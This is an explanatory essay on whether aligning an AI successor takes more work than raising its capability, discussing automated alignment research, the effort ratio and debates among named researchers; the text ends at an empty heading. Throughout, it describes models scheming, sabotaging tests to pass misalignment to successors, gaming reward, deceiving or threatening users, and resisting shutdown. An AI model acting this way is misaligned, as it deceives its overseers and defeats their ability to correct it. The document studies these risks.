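# Is it more work to make an AI successor safe than to make it more capable?

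## What is being compared

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, including when nobody is checking. AI capability is how much a system can do. For most of the field's history, humans did the research on both. The leading AI companies now plan to hand much of this research to AI systems, so that each generation helps design, train and align a more capable successor.

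Whether building AI successors stays safe depends partly on how much work it takes to make a successor safe compared with making it more capable. If safety takes a tenth of the work, a company can keep alignment in step with capability using a small part of its research effort. If it takes ten times the work, the company must either put most of its research into alignment or build successors that it cannot vouch for. Researchers disagree widely about which of these is closer to the truth, partly because they mean different things by "work" and "safe".

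### Why give alignment research to AI systems

Jan Leike's *alignment mvp* (2022), written when he worked on OpenAI's alignment team, starts from the premise that humans may be unable to find a complete solution to alignment on their own. An MVP, or minimal viable product, is the simplest version of a thing that is good enough to use. Leike's MVP for alignment is a sufficiently aligned AI system that speeds up the research needed to align more capable systems.

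Leike argued for automating alignment research because the field had more promising projects than people to carry them out, and automation would let an organisation turn computing power, and so money, into progress. Machines work fast and can try many things in parallel. Leike also thought it easier to judge an alignment idea than to come up with one, so humans could generate a hundred or a million proposals with a model and keep the best. The system would not need to be smarter than the best human experts. It would not need to be fully aligned either, since it could do useful research without open internet access and without telling its users everything it knew.

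OpenAI built a team around the idea in 2023. According to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, the team gave itself four years to solve alignment for superintelligent AI, or AI far beyond human ability. The team planned to first build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at about human level, then use it to work on the rest of the problem.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adopts Leike's term "alignment MVP" and defines it more precisely as AI labour that safely performs all the thinking tasks in alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. With such labour, developers can do at least as well as they would have with humans alone, and much faster. Carlsmith wants the speed because of two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems drive further gains in capability.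 In the other, safe access to capable AI systems improves people's ability to handle the next ones. If the capability loop takes off while safety research still depends on human researchers, who are slow and scarce, they run out of time unless the problem turns out to be small.

This milestone differs from handoff, the point at which AI systems do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors. Humans might keep checking an alignment MVP's output for a long time, stepping in only when they find a fault.

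AI companies now give similar reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher and notes that such a system could also do alignment research, but warns that OpenAI cannot assume alignment will keep pace. Leike observed in 2022 that day-to-day experimental work on alignment looks a lot like ordinary machine-learning research, so a system that can do alignment work may well speed up ordinary machine-learning research more than it speeds up alignment.

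### A chain of successors

The plan is structured like a proof by induction, which shows that a statement holds for the first case and that whenever it holds for one case, it holds for the next. Here the first case is an AI system that humans, with help from weaker AI systems, have aligned and that is good enough to take over the research. The inductive step is that each aligned system can build a more capable successor and align it. If both hold, every system in the chain is aligned, up to superintelligence, although humans aligned only the first.

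Unlike a step in a mathematical induction, a research project can fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each system has a 99% chance of aligning its successor, that the chances are independent, and that a failure is permanent. A chain of twenty steps then stays aligned about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is about 36%. Real chains may be less fragile, because people or other AI systems might notice a failure and go back to an earlier system. But a misaligned system can also hide the failure. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a "misalignment cycle" in which a misaligned system shapes its successor's training, sabotages the tests meant to catch the problem, and so passes its misalignment on to a more capable system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) allows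 for the same compounding, but also for the possibility that the models find alignment methods humans have missed, or have the wisdom to stop.

Each AI system in the chain has to build its successor and align it, and it might be able to do one but not the other. Some researchers expect the chain to break at a system that can build its successor but not align it, because alignment is harder to check than capability. Even if checking were not a problem, the two jobs would have to finish in a sensible order, so it matters how much work each one takes.

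### The effort ratio

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the comparison as a question about two amounts of labour. Take a capability level X and a higher level Y. How much thinking work does it take to get from X to Y? And, starting from the point where systems at level X are safe, how much does it take to reach the point where systems at level Y are safe? Dividing the second amount by the first gives the effort ratio:

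effort ratio = (effort to extend alignment from X to Y) ÷ (effort to raise capability from X to Y)

If a capability step takes 1,000 researcher-years and extending alignment across it takes 200, the ratio is 0.2.

The top of the fraction includes only new work. Methods that already keep systems at level X safe may have taken decades to develop, but if they work unchanged at level Y, they add almost nothing to it. The ratio is also specific to each step, so it could be 0.1 when a successor resembles its predecessor and 5 when someone changes the whole way of building AI.

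The comparison also depends on how one counts work that improves both safety and capability. For example, developers want to stop "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task, because it makes their products worse as well as being a safety problem. Greenblatt left such commercially useful fixes out of the safety budget when considering how much a company might spend on safety. Someone who counts them as alignment work will get a higher ratio of alignment to capability work from the same facts, at least if they stop counting them as capability work.

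How companies divide their resources doesn't measure the ratio either. *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (Business Today, 2026) reports that in one sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, or roughly one part safety to sixteen parts everything else. That split would match the effort ratio, in compute, only if 6% were just enough to keep alignment level with capability, and the figure alone gives no reason to think so.

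### Labour, compute and time

"Effort" can mean at least three things. Cognitive labour is thinking work by humans or AI systems, counted in researcher-years of a stated quality. Compute is computing power used for training, experiments or running the AI systems. Serial time is research time that adding researchers cannot shorten because the steps must happen in order, as when one experiment needs the result of the last.

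The same step can have a different ratio on each measure, as in this invented example. The compute row excludes the compute used to run the AI researchers.

| | To raise capability | To extend alignment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive labour | 1,000 researcher-years | 500 researcher-years | 0.5 |
| Compute for training and experiments | 100 units | 5 units | 0.05 |
| Serial time | 6 months | 12 months | 2 |

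In this story, the capability work consists of two three-month rounds of large, expensive training runs. The alignment work uses small models and little compute, but it takes four three-month rounds because the researchers must train a test model, watch how it behaves over long tasks, change the method and try again. Alignment is therefore almost no work when measured in compute, and half as much work as capability when measured in staff. But if the two efforts start together, the company would have to wait six months after the capability work ends for the alignment work to finish, and another 10,000 AI researchers would not shorten the wait.

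Which measure matters most depends on which input is scarce, and that is changing. Anthropic observes that writing code and running experiments now take almost no human time, though they still require compute. OpenAI expects that compute may limit research more as other bottlenecks ease. Pistillo and colleagues report an estimate by leading AI researchers that a company with the world's most brilliant staff but a hundredth of the compute would probably make less progress than companies make today. If that is right, a ratio in researcher-years alone describes capability research poorly. Alignment may need a different mix of inputs. According to Business Today, Anthropic cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of its safety effort because some safety research relies more on human expertise.

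Once AI systems do the research, labour and compute become partly the same resource, because running AI researchers takes computing power. Serial time stays more separate, because a faster AI system can shorten the thinking between experiments but not a month-long training run.

### What counts as aligned

So far "aligned" has done a lot of work without a definition, and the top half of the ratio depends on it.

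A weak standard counts an AI system as aligned if it does not scheme, meaning that it does not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden goal. Many systems could meet that standard and still be poor at aligning a successor. They might overrate their own results, submit work that looks finished but isn't, or underperform on questions whose answers are hard to check. A middle standard therefore also requires that the system can be trusted with hard research. Greenblatt asks for this before handing over safety research: the system should have sound judgement about what is true and do its best work on tasks that are hard to check.

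A still more demanding standard would require a system to share human values completely, so that it would act well in any situation, with any amount of power and with nobody able to correct it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether a model sticks to given objectives, from value alignment, which is whether it can generalise from a set of principles. According to The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay* (2026), he considers value alignment harder because smarter systems meet situations increasingly unlike those they were trained on.

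A stricter safety standard requires more alignment work but no more capability work. Two people who agree on all the facts can therefore give very different ratios of alignment work to capability work. One might say 0.1 because they only require that the system not scheme, while the other might say 10 because they require it to share human values completely.

In a chain of successors, each system must be safe enough for the next step to work, which roughly means that it can be trusted with hard research. An absence of scheming is not enough, since an honest but careless system can approve a successor that schemes. Complete agreement with human values is more than the early systems need, and Leike deliberately avoids requiring it in his proposal. Trustworthiness gets harder to achieve along the chain because the research gets harder. At the far end, with a superintelligence that no one could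 overrule, complete agreement with human values may be the only meaningful standard left.

### The first system and the later steps

The effort ratio for the later steps excludes the work of aligning the first system in the chain. That work happens only once, and humans do most of it, with help from AI systems that they do not fully trust. AI systems do the work at each later step.

Greenblatt calls a system capable enough to take over all safety work a "deferable AI" and splits the problem into two questions, with separate odds for each. The first is whether developers will be able to align a deferable AI by the time they can build one. The second is whether an aligned deferable AI can keep its successors aligned while capability research continues.

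Carlsmith sorts the possible failures in a similar way. Developers may never get safe research out of AI systems capable of doing it. Or they may get it and still fail, either because no amount of research at top human level would solve the problem, or because they did not give it enough time or resources. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about the amount of work needed to build an alignment MVP. It cannot be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and Carlsmith thinks it is much easier, though he grants that others dispute this.

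Aligning the first system could be much harder or much easier than aligning each later one. The first system may be very hard to align and every later step easy, in which case nearly all the danger comes before handoff, while humans are still doing much of the work. Or the first system may be easy to align, because it closely resembles models that people already know well, and the later steps may take steadily more work. The second case would be worse to live through, because everything would look fine at handoff. Someone who says that "alignment is hard" may mean either. Experiments on today's models bear most directly on the first system. Any evidence about steps between systems that are both beyond human level has to be extrapolated.

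### How much of the work AI does already

AI systems do a large share of the work of building AI, but humans still make the decisions. By November 2026, AI was writing more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, Pistillo and colleagues report. AI also led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. AI "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request, while humans supervise, correct its course and approve the result. At OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents were doing 5.7 workdays of work for every human workday by November, up from 3.1 in mid-August.

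Humans still set the main research directions and make the big decisions, such as whether to release a model. Anthropic found that humans were involved in every part of the research it measured. OpenAI found that, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of those its agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. More of the checking than of the decision-making has been automated. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review less than 0.01% of what the agents at these companies do, and leave most of the rest to automated monitors.

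These are the companies' own numbers, and they are rough. Anthropic worked out its 26% from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how fast research moves. There is one hint about how the work divides between capability and safety, though it covers only the July week. Safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute overall that week, but about 12% of the compute behind AI-driven research, on what Business Today describes as conservative estimates.

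## The view that aligning a successor takes little extra work

The idea that alignment might need only a little extra work recurs in a long argument between Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group. MIRI's researchers wanted people to build AI on principles they understood, while Christiano wanted a way to align whatever machine learning produced, however messy. Wei Dai, who thought both sides were too hopeful, objected that alignment with complex human values was unlikely to happen without extra work. Christiano replied that the hope was "to do a sublinear amount of additional work, not to get it for free".

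### Sublinear overhead

Christiano's *Desiderata for AI alignment* (2017) defines a successful alignment strategy as one that needs a fraction of resources, both for research and for running the aligned systems, that falls towards zero as AI becomes more powerful.

In the invented example below, alignment takes half as much work as capability at the start. That ratio stays the same in the linear case, while in the sublinear case alignment work grows with the square root of capability work.

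| Total capability work (researcher-years) | Total alignment work, linear | Total alignment work, sublinear |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 5,000 |

In the sublinear case, the alignment work needed still grows a hundredfold, but its ratio to capability work falls from 0.5 to 0.005. A company that does 5 years of alignment work for every 100 years of capability work would do a tenth of what it needs in the first row, exactly enough in the second and ten times enough in the third.

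Christiano had in mind a method that would take whatever a research programme had produced, such as hardware, model designs and training algorithms, and use it to build an aligned system about as capable as the one the programme would have built anyway. If the method works however powerful the hardware, designs and algorithms are, improving them also improves the aligned system, and nobody has to redo the alignment work. Christiano first spoke of a fixed amount of work per research programme, then withdrew that as too strong and settled on "sublinear". He expected such a method to exist for some research programmes but not others.

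He had no proof, but he said he had seen no strong argument that the overhead must be linear. He found it plausible that alignment adds something like 100% to the work, but also that it adds only 1%. In *Scalable AI control*, an Arbital essay from the same period, he guessed that doing nothing special would be enough, because by the time developers are good at building AI that does anything, they will be good at building AI that does what they want. He still thought the problem worth working on, in case that guess was wrong.

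*Desiderata for AI alignment* is more guarded, because it sets a goal rather than making a forecast. Christiano thought most research programmes were very unlikely to meet that goal. He made it demanding partly because of competition. If aligned systems cost much more, whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will by default build the most efficient systems. This cost is usually called the "alignment tax", which EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines as the extra cost of aligned AI compared with unaligned AI. It is broader than the effort ratio, since an aligned system might take little research to develop and still be expensive to run.

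Sublinear growth also doesn't guarantee that alignment takes little extra work. If every figure in the last column were ten times larger, the growth would still be sublinear, but alignment would take five times as much work as capability in the first row. A ratio that improves later doesn't help a company whose first few successors fall in that row. And a linear overhead can be harmless if it is small enough. Christiano, for example, would have been happy with a technique that made AI systems just 1% harder to deploy.

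Wei Dai pointed out another way for the work to grow. Researchers might know how to align systems built with technique A and systems built with technique B, but not systems that combine the two. Christiano planned to get A working, then B, then the combination, and he expected the combination to be manageable in many cases once both parts were. But if most pairs needed their own fix, the work would grow much faster than the number of techniques, since ten techniques make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950.

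### Aligning only the next system

Christiano wanted a method that would keep working as AI became much more powerful. A chain of successors might not need a method that scales that far. Josh Clymer (writing as joshc, 2025) makes this case in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, arguing against a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In Clymer's summary, the book's core argument is that developers cannot predict what an AI will do once it is far more intelligent and has options it never had in training, because they train it in situations where it can do little harm.

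Clymer answers that a chain of successors splits that jump into small steps: "No system needs to align an AI system that is vastly smarter than itself." The work per step need not grow much, because the overseers improve along with the systems they oversee. More capable systems produce work that is harder for humans to check, but they can also do more of the checking, and they may find it easier than people do to interpret another AI's internal workings. There would also be a lot of this labour, since 10,000 copies of the best human researchers, each running at ten times human speed, would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in a year.

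On this view, the first system can be imperfectly aligned. Clymer's example starts with agents that reliably follow instructions on machine-learning research tasks that take a human expert 12 months. Developers ask them to build a system that can be trusted with 24-month tasks. That system then builds one that can be trusted with work outside machine learning, such as diplomacy. Over many rounds, the systems become more capable and can be trusted with a wider range of tasks.

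A 12-month agent can build a trustworthy 24-month agent only if doing so is a 12-month task. Clymer suggests two ways weaker agents could train a stronger one. Many 12-month agents could work together to grade one 24-month agent. Or they could collect hard forecasting questions about past events, withhold the answers, and use them to grade the stronger agent's forecasts. The second method needs questions with known answers, which much of alignment research lacks.

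The condition also has to hold at every later step. Suppose aligning a successor takes 12 months of work at first, but four times as long each time the successor's task length doubles. Agents that can do 24-month tasks then face a 48-month job. They might manage by splitting it between copies, but after a few more doublings the gap is much wider, and some of the work may have to be done in sequence. Small steps in capability therefore keep the work of alignment manageable only if alignment also gets just a little harder at each step.

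Vaniver, a commenter on Clymer's essay, thinks that different levels of capability bring different kinds of alignment problem, and that solving one does little to solve the next. An overseer that has stopped making up facts is better than one that hasn't, but that barely helps it stop another model from flattering its users. Vaniver compares this to computer security, where fixing holes doesn't bring a system steadily closer to having none, because new features open new ones.

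Vaniver also notes that some alignment may be lost at each step, and such losses compound over a long chain. The smaller steps in Clymer's argument are each easier, but there are more of them, so halving their size helps only if it at least halves the risk in each. It may well do so for risks that come from unfamiliarity. It is less likely to do so for the risk of crossing a threshold, such as the point at which a system first becomes able to fool its overseers, because some step has to cross it however small the steps are.

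Vaniver objects that Clymer starts by assuming a solution to alignment for the first system. Clymer replies that this system only has to do year-long research tasks as instructed, after training on very similar tasks, which is much less demanding than being safe with unlimited power. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would already be too smart and too dangerous to trust. Clymer doesn't think such an AI needs to be smarter than human geniuses, but he grants that AI agents may already be scheming by the time they can do hard research. He calls the question messy and thinks either outcome is possible.

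### The basin of good deference

Clymer's chain needs systems that improve on the alignment they were given. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt calls the range of starting points from which this would happen the "basin of good deference". An AI system that starts anywhere in this basin would make its successors more aligned, wiser and better at managing the situation than it is itself. "Deference" here means handoff in a broad sense, in which the AI systems also handle outside dangers and make the strategic decisions.

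The idea extends an older one, that a system with enough corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction from people, will help people make it more corrigible. Greenblatt thinks corrigibility is too narrow for handoff, because a system can be willing to accept correction and still make a disastrous decision. The system also has to be wise and competent, and each generation has to give its successor more of those qualities.

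A simple invented model shows what difference the basin makes. The first system has 10 units of "misalignment", and each new generation adds 1 unit of its own. If each system also removes half of the misalignment it inherits, misalignment settles at about 2 units. If each system instead makes the inherited part 10% worse, misalignment passes 120 units after twenty generations. The first case is inside the basin, where systems correct enough inherited misalignment to keep the small errors that worry critics of the small-step argument from piling up.

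The model leaves out the edge of the basin because it sets in advance how well the systems correct errors, when in reality this would depend on how good they are to begin with. A slightly careless system might catch most of its mistakes, but a more careless one might see its own mistakes as improvements.

To qualify, systems must first meet Greenblatt's standard for handing over safety research: they must not scheme, must have sound judgement and must do their best work even on tasks that nobody can check well. They must also stay corrigible to a group of people or a human institution, and stay aligned through what is eventually the equivalent of decades of human research, while they learn more about their situation and pick up ideas from one another. Their alignment doesn't need to last that long at the start, because systems that stay aligned for a few years' worth of work could use that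 time to make it last longer. Greenblatt guesses that most of the difficulty is in getting systems to safely match top human experts for even a month, rather than in extending that month to a decade.

The systems must do all this in limited time, while other companies and countries build their own AI. Improving their successors very slowly would not be enough, although the systems might gain time, for example by helping to negotiate a slowdown. Humans could also make up for some weaknesses at first, perhaps by keeping control of strategy until they could trust later systems with it.

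Greenblatt suggests that the first system should match the best human safety experts in judgement, wisdom and research ability, and put in about as much effort as they do to make things go well. He says that nobody really knows whether this would be enough. To make this standard easier to meet, he would hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed, since he expects more capable systems to be more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. The systems he would hand over to would already work much faster than people, and could decide for themselves when it was safe to build something smarter.

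Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works and how easy it is to get into. He worries more that it is very hard to reach than that it doesn't exist. It may also be hard to tell whether a system is in the basin, which would leave it unclear how much effort the system should spend on improving its alignment.

Even inside the basin, where a system wants to align its successor well and knows how to go about it, alignment may still take a great deal of work. Greenblatt expects alignment's share of the effort to become small eventually, once someone finds methods that keep working as AI improves, but allows that before then alignment might take ten times as much effort as capability.

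### A cost paid once

How much work alignment takes depends a lot on how much of it each generation can reuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alignment method takes 1,000 researcher-years to develop and 20 to adapt to each new generation, while each capability step takes 1,000. If the method lasts for ten generations, alignment takes 12% as much work as capability on average. If it lasts for two, the figure is 52%, and if every generation needs a new method, it is 102%.

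Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one piece of evidence that alignment methods keep working on new models. People compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers have used versions of this method on several generations of language models without starting again each time. Clymer adds that models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also follow them in other languages and in programming. He explains that a model already has the concept of following instructions from its earlier training on text, so it takes little extra data to bring out the behaviour.

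That is encouraging, but it concerns new tasks for the same model, and a successor may differ from its predecessor in other ways too. Christiano's *Scalable AI control* describes how a method can stop working as a system becomes more capable. In his example, a user has a button that rewards an AI system for doing what the user asks. The button works only while the system is weak. A system that plans parties better than the user can judge will learn to produce plans that look good to the user, whether or not the parties would be good. A still more capable system might deceive or threaten the user to get more reward.

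A method can also become obsolete without becoming dangerous. Christiano's example is a self-driving car trained to copy human drivers. However good the learning algorithm gets, the car will still take hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, because human drivers do. Other cars will eventually drive better, and a developer who wants to keep up will have to drop the method. If a safe method limits capability, a company in a race may drop it as soon as it would drop an unsafe one.

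A record of alignment methods carrying over from one generation of AI to the next is good evidence that they will carry over again if the next generation is much like the last. It is weaker evidence about a successor with a new design, and AI systems that do research at great speed may change designs more often than people have. It also provides little evidence about what happens once AI systems can do things that people cannot judge.

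Another reason to expect a low ratio is that companies will do some of the work anyway. Greenblatt expects ordinary commercial incentives to cover part of the work handoff requires, likely including some of the hardest parts, because customers also want AI that does good work on tasks they can't easily check. *The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further and describes possible alignment techniques that would also make a system more capable. In the best case, such a technique would remove the danger and improve capability so much that every developer would have to adopt it. This would reduce separate alignment work only on problems where the same fix improves both safety and usefulness. Hidden scheming is unlikely to be one of them, since a scheming AI has reason to be useful until it no longer needs to be.

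### Does alignment generalise further than capability?

A method lasts longer if what it teaches still applies in new situations, or "generalises". Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* that capabilities generalise better than alignment, so a system could remain skilled in an unfamiliar situation but stop behaving well. Beren Millidge (2024) takes the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. He started from a conjecture, made in a paper on RLHF, that a reward model usually generalises better than the model it is used to train.

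Millidge's main claim is that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Reward models are often a small layer on top of a large language model, and they work well without much training effort. In mathematics, checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one. Most people can tell whether a described situation would be good, but far fewer could make it happen. Young children also know what they want long before they are good at getting it.

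Millidge also thinks that AI systems learn human values almost as a by-product. People write about their values constantly, so a model trained on human text learns to judge situations about as well as people do. When it is unsure, it can treat an unfamiliar outcome as bad. There is no similar shortcut for capability, because a system has to explore to achieve something difficult. If he is right, the training that makes a successor more capable will also improve its understanding of human values, and aligning it will take little extra work.

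The small size of reward models suggests that alignment takes little extra work once a capable model exists. Millidge also argued that capability is the harder part because AI agents handled long real-world tasks badly. That evidence is weaker now, since agents have improved so much since 2024 that they do a large share of AI research. Caution also has limits, because a system can't do the job of designing new kinds of AI if it treats everything unfamiliar as bad.

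The bigger difficulty is that an AI can understand human values without acting on them. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes this objection, arguing that neural network training tends to favour simple solutions, which helps a model stay capable in new situations but helps much less in keeping it aligned. On this account, confusion about what supervisors want is not the main obstacle, because a schemer (an AI that pretends to be aligned while pursuing other goals) may know exactly what they want and use that knowledge to pass their tests.

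Millidge concedes part of this. He writes that he does not fully understand how to instil values in an AI system whose behaviour comes partly from trained habits and partly from planning. He also warns that a reward model can have blind spots, and that a system trained hard to score well may find and exploit them, especially if it is much more powerful than the reward model. Clymer's small steps would help, since each judge would be only slightly weaker than the system it judged. But each judge would then have to be a large, capable model, which would remove part of the saving that Millidge saw in small reward models.

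## The view that alignment takes far more work

Joe Rogero's *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel* (2025) rejects an assumption behind the case for a small overhead, that the first system in the chain can be imperfectly aligned as long as later ones improve on it. Rogero thinks that alignment is at least as hard as capability and probably much harder, and that a partly aligned system is still an opponent and will act like one once it can win. The essay is part of *Against Muddling Through*, a sequence that argues mainly with Greenblatt, because Rogero considers Greenblatt's handoff plan a clear version of what many people believe.

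### Good as a smaller target than smart

Rogero's argument starts from algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A million repetitions of "AB" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million random letters need a program about as long as the letters themselves. Rogero thinks the core of intelligence is simple in this sense, because it consists of searching through the possible actions, working out which one best serves some goal, and taking it. He thinks human values are complicated, and he would be shocked if his own fitted into a few pages. He expects one particular complicated thing to take more work to build than one particular simple thing, so he expects making an AI good to take more work than making it smart.

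The philosopher William MacAskill objects that most directions in which you can fire a gun miss the target, but you can't infer much from that about your chances if you aim. Rogero answers that aiming doesn't help when the target is far out of range. He sees two ways to aim an AI at human values. Developers could write the values down exactly, which philosophers have tried to do for millennia with modest success. Or they could make the AI want to work out what people value and then act on it, but that requires a training method known to produce this motive, and Rogero doesn't think anyone has one. Training an AI to imitate people would not work, because people often act against their own values. Making an AI more capable doesn't require such careful aim, because training on many kinds of hard problems makes it better at solving problems in general. Rogero would therefore expect even a developer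 who split its resources equally between alignment and capability to make much faster progress on capability.

One weakness of the argument is that complexity depends on what you already have. A full description of Paris would fill a library, but a taxi driver who knows the city needs only an address. Similarly, K(V), the length of the shortest full description of human values V, may be large while K(V | M), the extra information needed to pick out those values given everything a trained model M has learned, is small. The second quantity matters more to someone who is training M. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that language models learn early in training what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean, which makes these concepts more likely to shape the models' motivations.

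A model can understand honesty without being honest, and we can't judge from complexity how hard it is to get from understanding honesty to being honest. Capability isn't simple in practice either, as Rogero grants, since language models needed billions of parameters before they seemed clever. The argument is a good reason not to expect human values to appear in an AI by accident, but we can't use it to estimate the ratio of alignment work to capability work.

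### Why capability might generalise further

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares expects a system's alignment to fail when it becomes able to do things far outside its training, even though its capabilities keep working. He calls this change a "sharp left turn". Accurate beliefs and good planning help with almost any goal, so many different kinds of training teach them, and a system that has learned some of these skills tends to pick up the rest. Soares compares this to sliding into a well. But the same skills serve any goal, and he sees no similar pull towards the goals the system's developers intended.

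Growing capability can also undo alignment that seemed to work. Suppose developers have trained a system to let them switch it off. Almost any goal gives the system a reason to resist, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. A weak system may never notice this, but a stronger one will.

Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and so humans evolved appetites for food and sex. When humans became clever enough to understand what selection had favoured, they kept those appetites and invented contraception rather than making it their aim to leave more descendants.

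If Soares is right, the methods that kept one system safe may be useless for its successor. Developers might not discover this until the successor is already too capable to correct, which would be worse than knowing they had to develop a new method for every generation.

Carlsmith doubts that the analogy with evolution holds. Selection could not have made early humans care about their genetic fitness, because they had no such concept, whereas a language model has the concept of honesty long before its training is finished. He also thinks people who worry about alignment count it against AI when a model behaves badly in an unfamiliar situation, but learn too little when one behaves well. Soares names in advance some successes that would not reassure him, such as a model that answers moral questions well, because he expects to see them before the turn anyway. His position is consistent, but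 he admits the inconvenient result that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of this debate, traces part of the disagreement between Soares and Millidge, who holds the opposite view, to different assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI. Alignment is more likely to keep up when people are correcting a system's mistakes than when the system is learning on its own. Almost all the evidence so far comes from systems that people trained and supervised. AI research would no longer happen under those conditions after handoff, so Millidge could be right about today's models and Soares right about later ones.

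### Researchers who do not stack

Soares compares solving alignment to mastering a new field of science, which people have done many times, and he doesn't think the problem is extraordinarily difficult in itself. He worries that few people work on what he considers the hard parts, and that adding more people may not speed up the work much. He says alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that each has a separate vision of how to solve the problem and the others can do little to help carry it out.

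Suppose each vision takes 30 years of work. If people could divide that work freely, ten of them would finish one vision in 3 years, and 1,010 would finish it in 11 days. If they cannot divide it, each researcher works on a separate vision, and adding a thousand researchers to the first ten adds a thousand visions, but each one still takes 30 years.

The newcomers help a little, because some people are quicker than others. Suppose the time each researcher needs follows a bell curve around 30 years, with a standard deviation of 2 years. On average, the quickest of ten researchers then finishes after about 27 years, and the quickest of 1,010 after about 23 and a half. Having about a hundred times as many people shortens the wait by an eighth. If the first ten already have a decade's head start, that gain disappears, because the quickest of them needs only another 17 years.

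Adding a thousand researchers improves the odds that somebody is on the right track. If one vision in 200 would work, a group of ten researchers has about a 5% chance of including someone with a workable one, while a group of 1,010 has a chance of over 99%. So hiring many more people can make sense even if they can't build on each other's work, but mainly because it makes success more likely rather than faster.

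Another of Soares's toy models includes both kinds of work. In it, alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years, of which 900 split into five-year pieces that many people can do side by side. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, no matter how many people work on them. The project therefore takes at least 25 years, although nine-tenths of the work could be finished much sooner. For the 25-year pieces, Soares has in mind work that needs new concepts, as general relativity did. He thinks a field sometimes has to train a new generation in a flawed framework before anyone sees how to replace it.

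Simon Lermen, commenting on Rogero's essay, compares the problem to an excavation. If the ground is all sand, more people with shovels will clear it. If there is bedrock under the sand, which Lermen thinks is more likely, they will make good progress for a while and then stop. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) tends toward the opposite view, arguing that safety work in most fields consists of adding precautions and fixing odd cases until the result is safe enough, which is painstaking but rarely depends on one great discovery. It doesn't rule out that alignment needs some missing body of theory, as aircraft safety needed aerodynamics.

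AI researchers could change these calculations because they can think faster than people as well as work in greater numbers. Suppose 20 of the 25 years in Soares's model are spent thinking and 5 are spent waiting for experiments. AI researchers who think twenty times as fast as humans would finish the thinking in 1 year, so the whole piece would take 6 years, 5 of them spent waiting. The AI researchers would also have to be capable of the original thinking that the model requires. If they sped up capability research just as much, alignment would finish earlier but gain no time relative to capability.

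### How much longer an aligned project takes

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, compares two projects with the same ideas and computing power. One cuts every corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can but is careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky expects the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. So if the first project took two years, the second would take at least three, and if the first took ten, the second would take at least twelve.

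He bases this on other engineering projects where failure has serious consequences. Most of the cost of a rocket goes into stopping it from exploding, and NASA has written some nearly bug-free software at a hundred times the usual cost per line. An aligned AI would need extra parts for monitoring, and its developers would test it for longer and wait for people to approve its major decisions. They would also have to reject some quick solutions because they couldn't understand them.

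When developers compete, even a modest delay becomes a serious problem. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn*, a list from July 2017, concludes that a careful group would need more than a year's lead over its rivals. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, from 2021, Yudkowsky expected the next group to be three months to two years behind, which he thought was too little time to align a system powerful enough to stop that group.

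His best-known estimate, from the *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), is longer. He noted that it had taken more than 60 years to go from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of the day, and wrote that making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long, which means at least 30 years.

Both estimates are minimums. The minimum extra time in the 2017 estimate is at most half the length of a project, and 30 years is half of 60. But the effort ratio counts only work that is still to be done, and by 2023 the 60 years of capability work were over. If superintelligence was another 5 years away and alignment another 30, the ratio in serial time was 6. On this account, alignment takes far more work from here largely because it is so far behind capability.

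Yudkowsky bases his estimate on a low standard for success. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". Someone who disagrees with him can't bring the estimate down much by lowering that standard.

### Getting it right the first time

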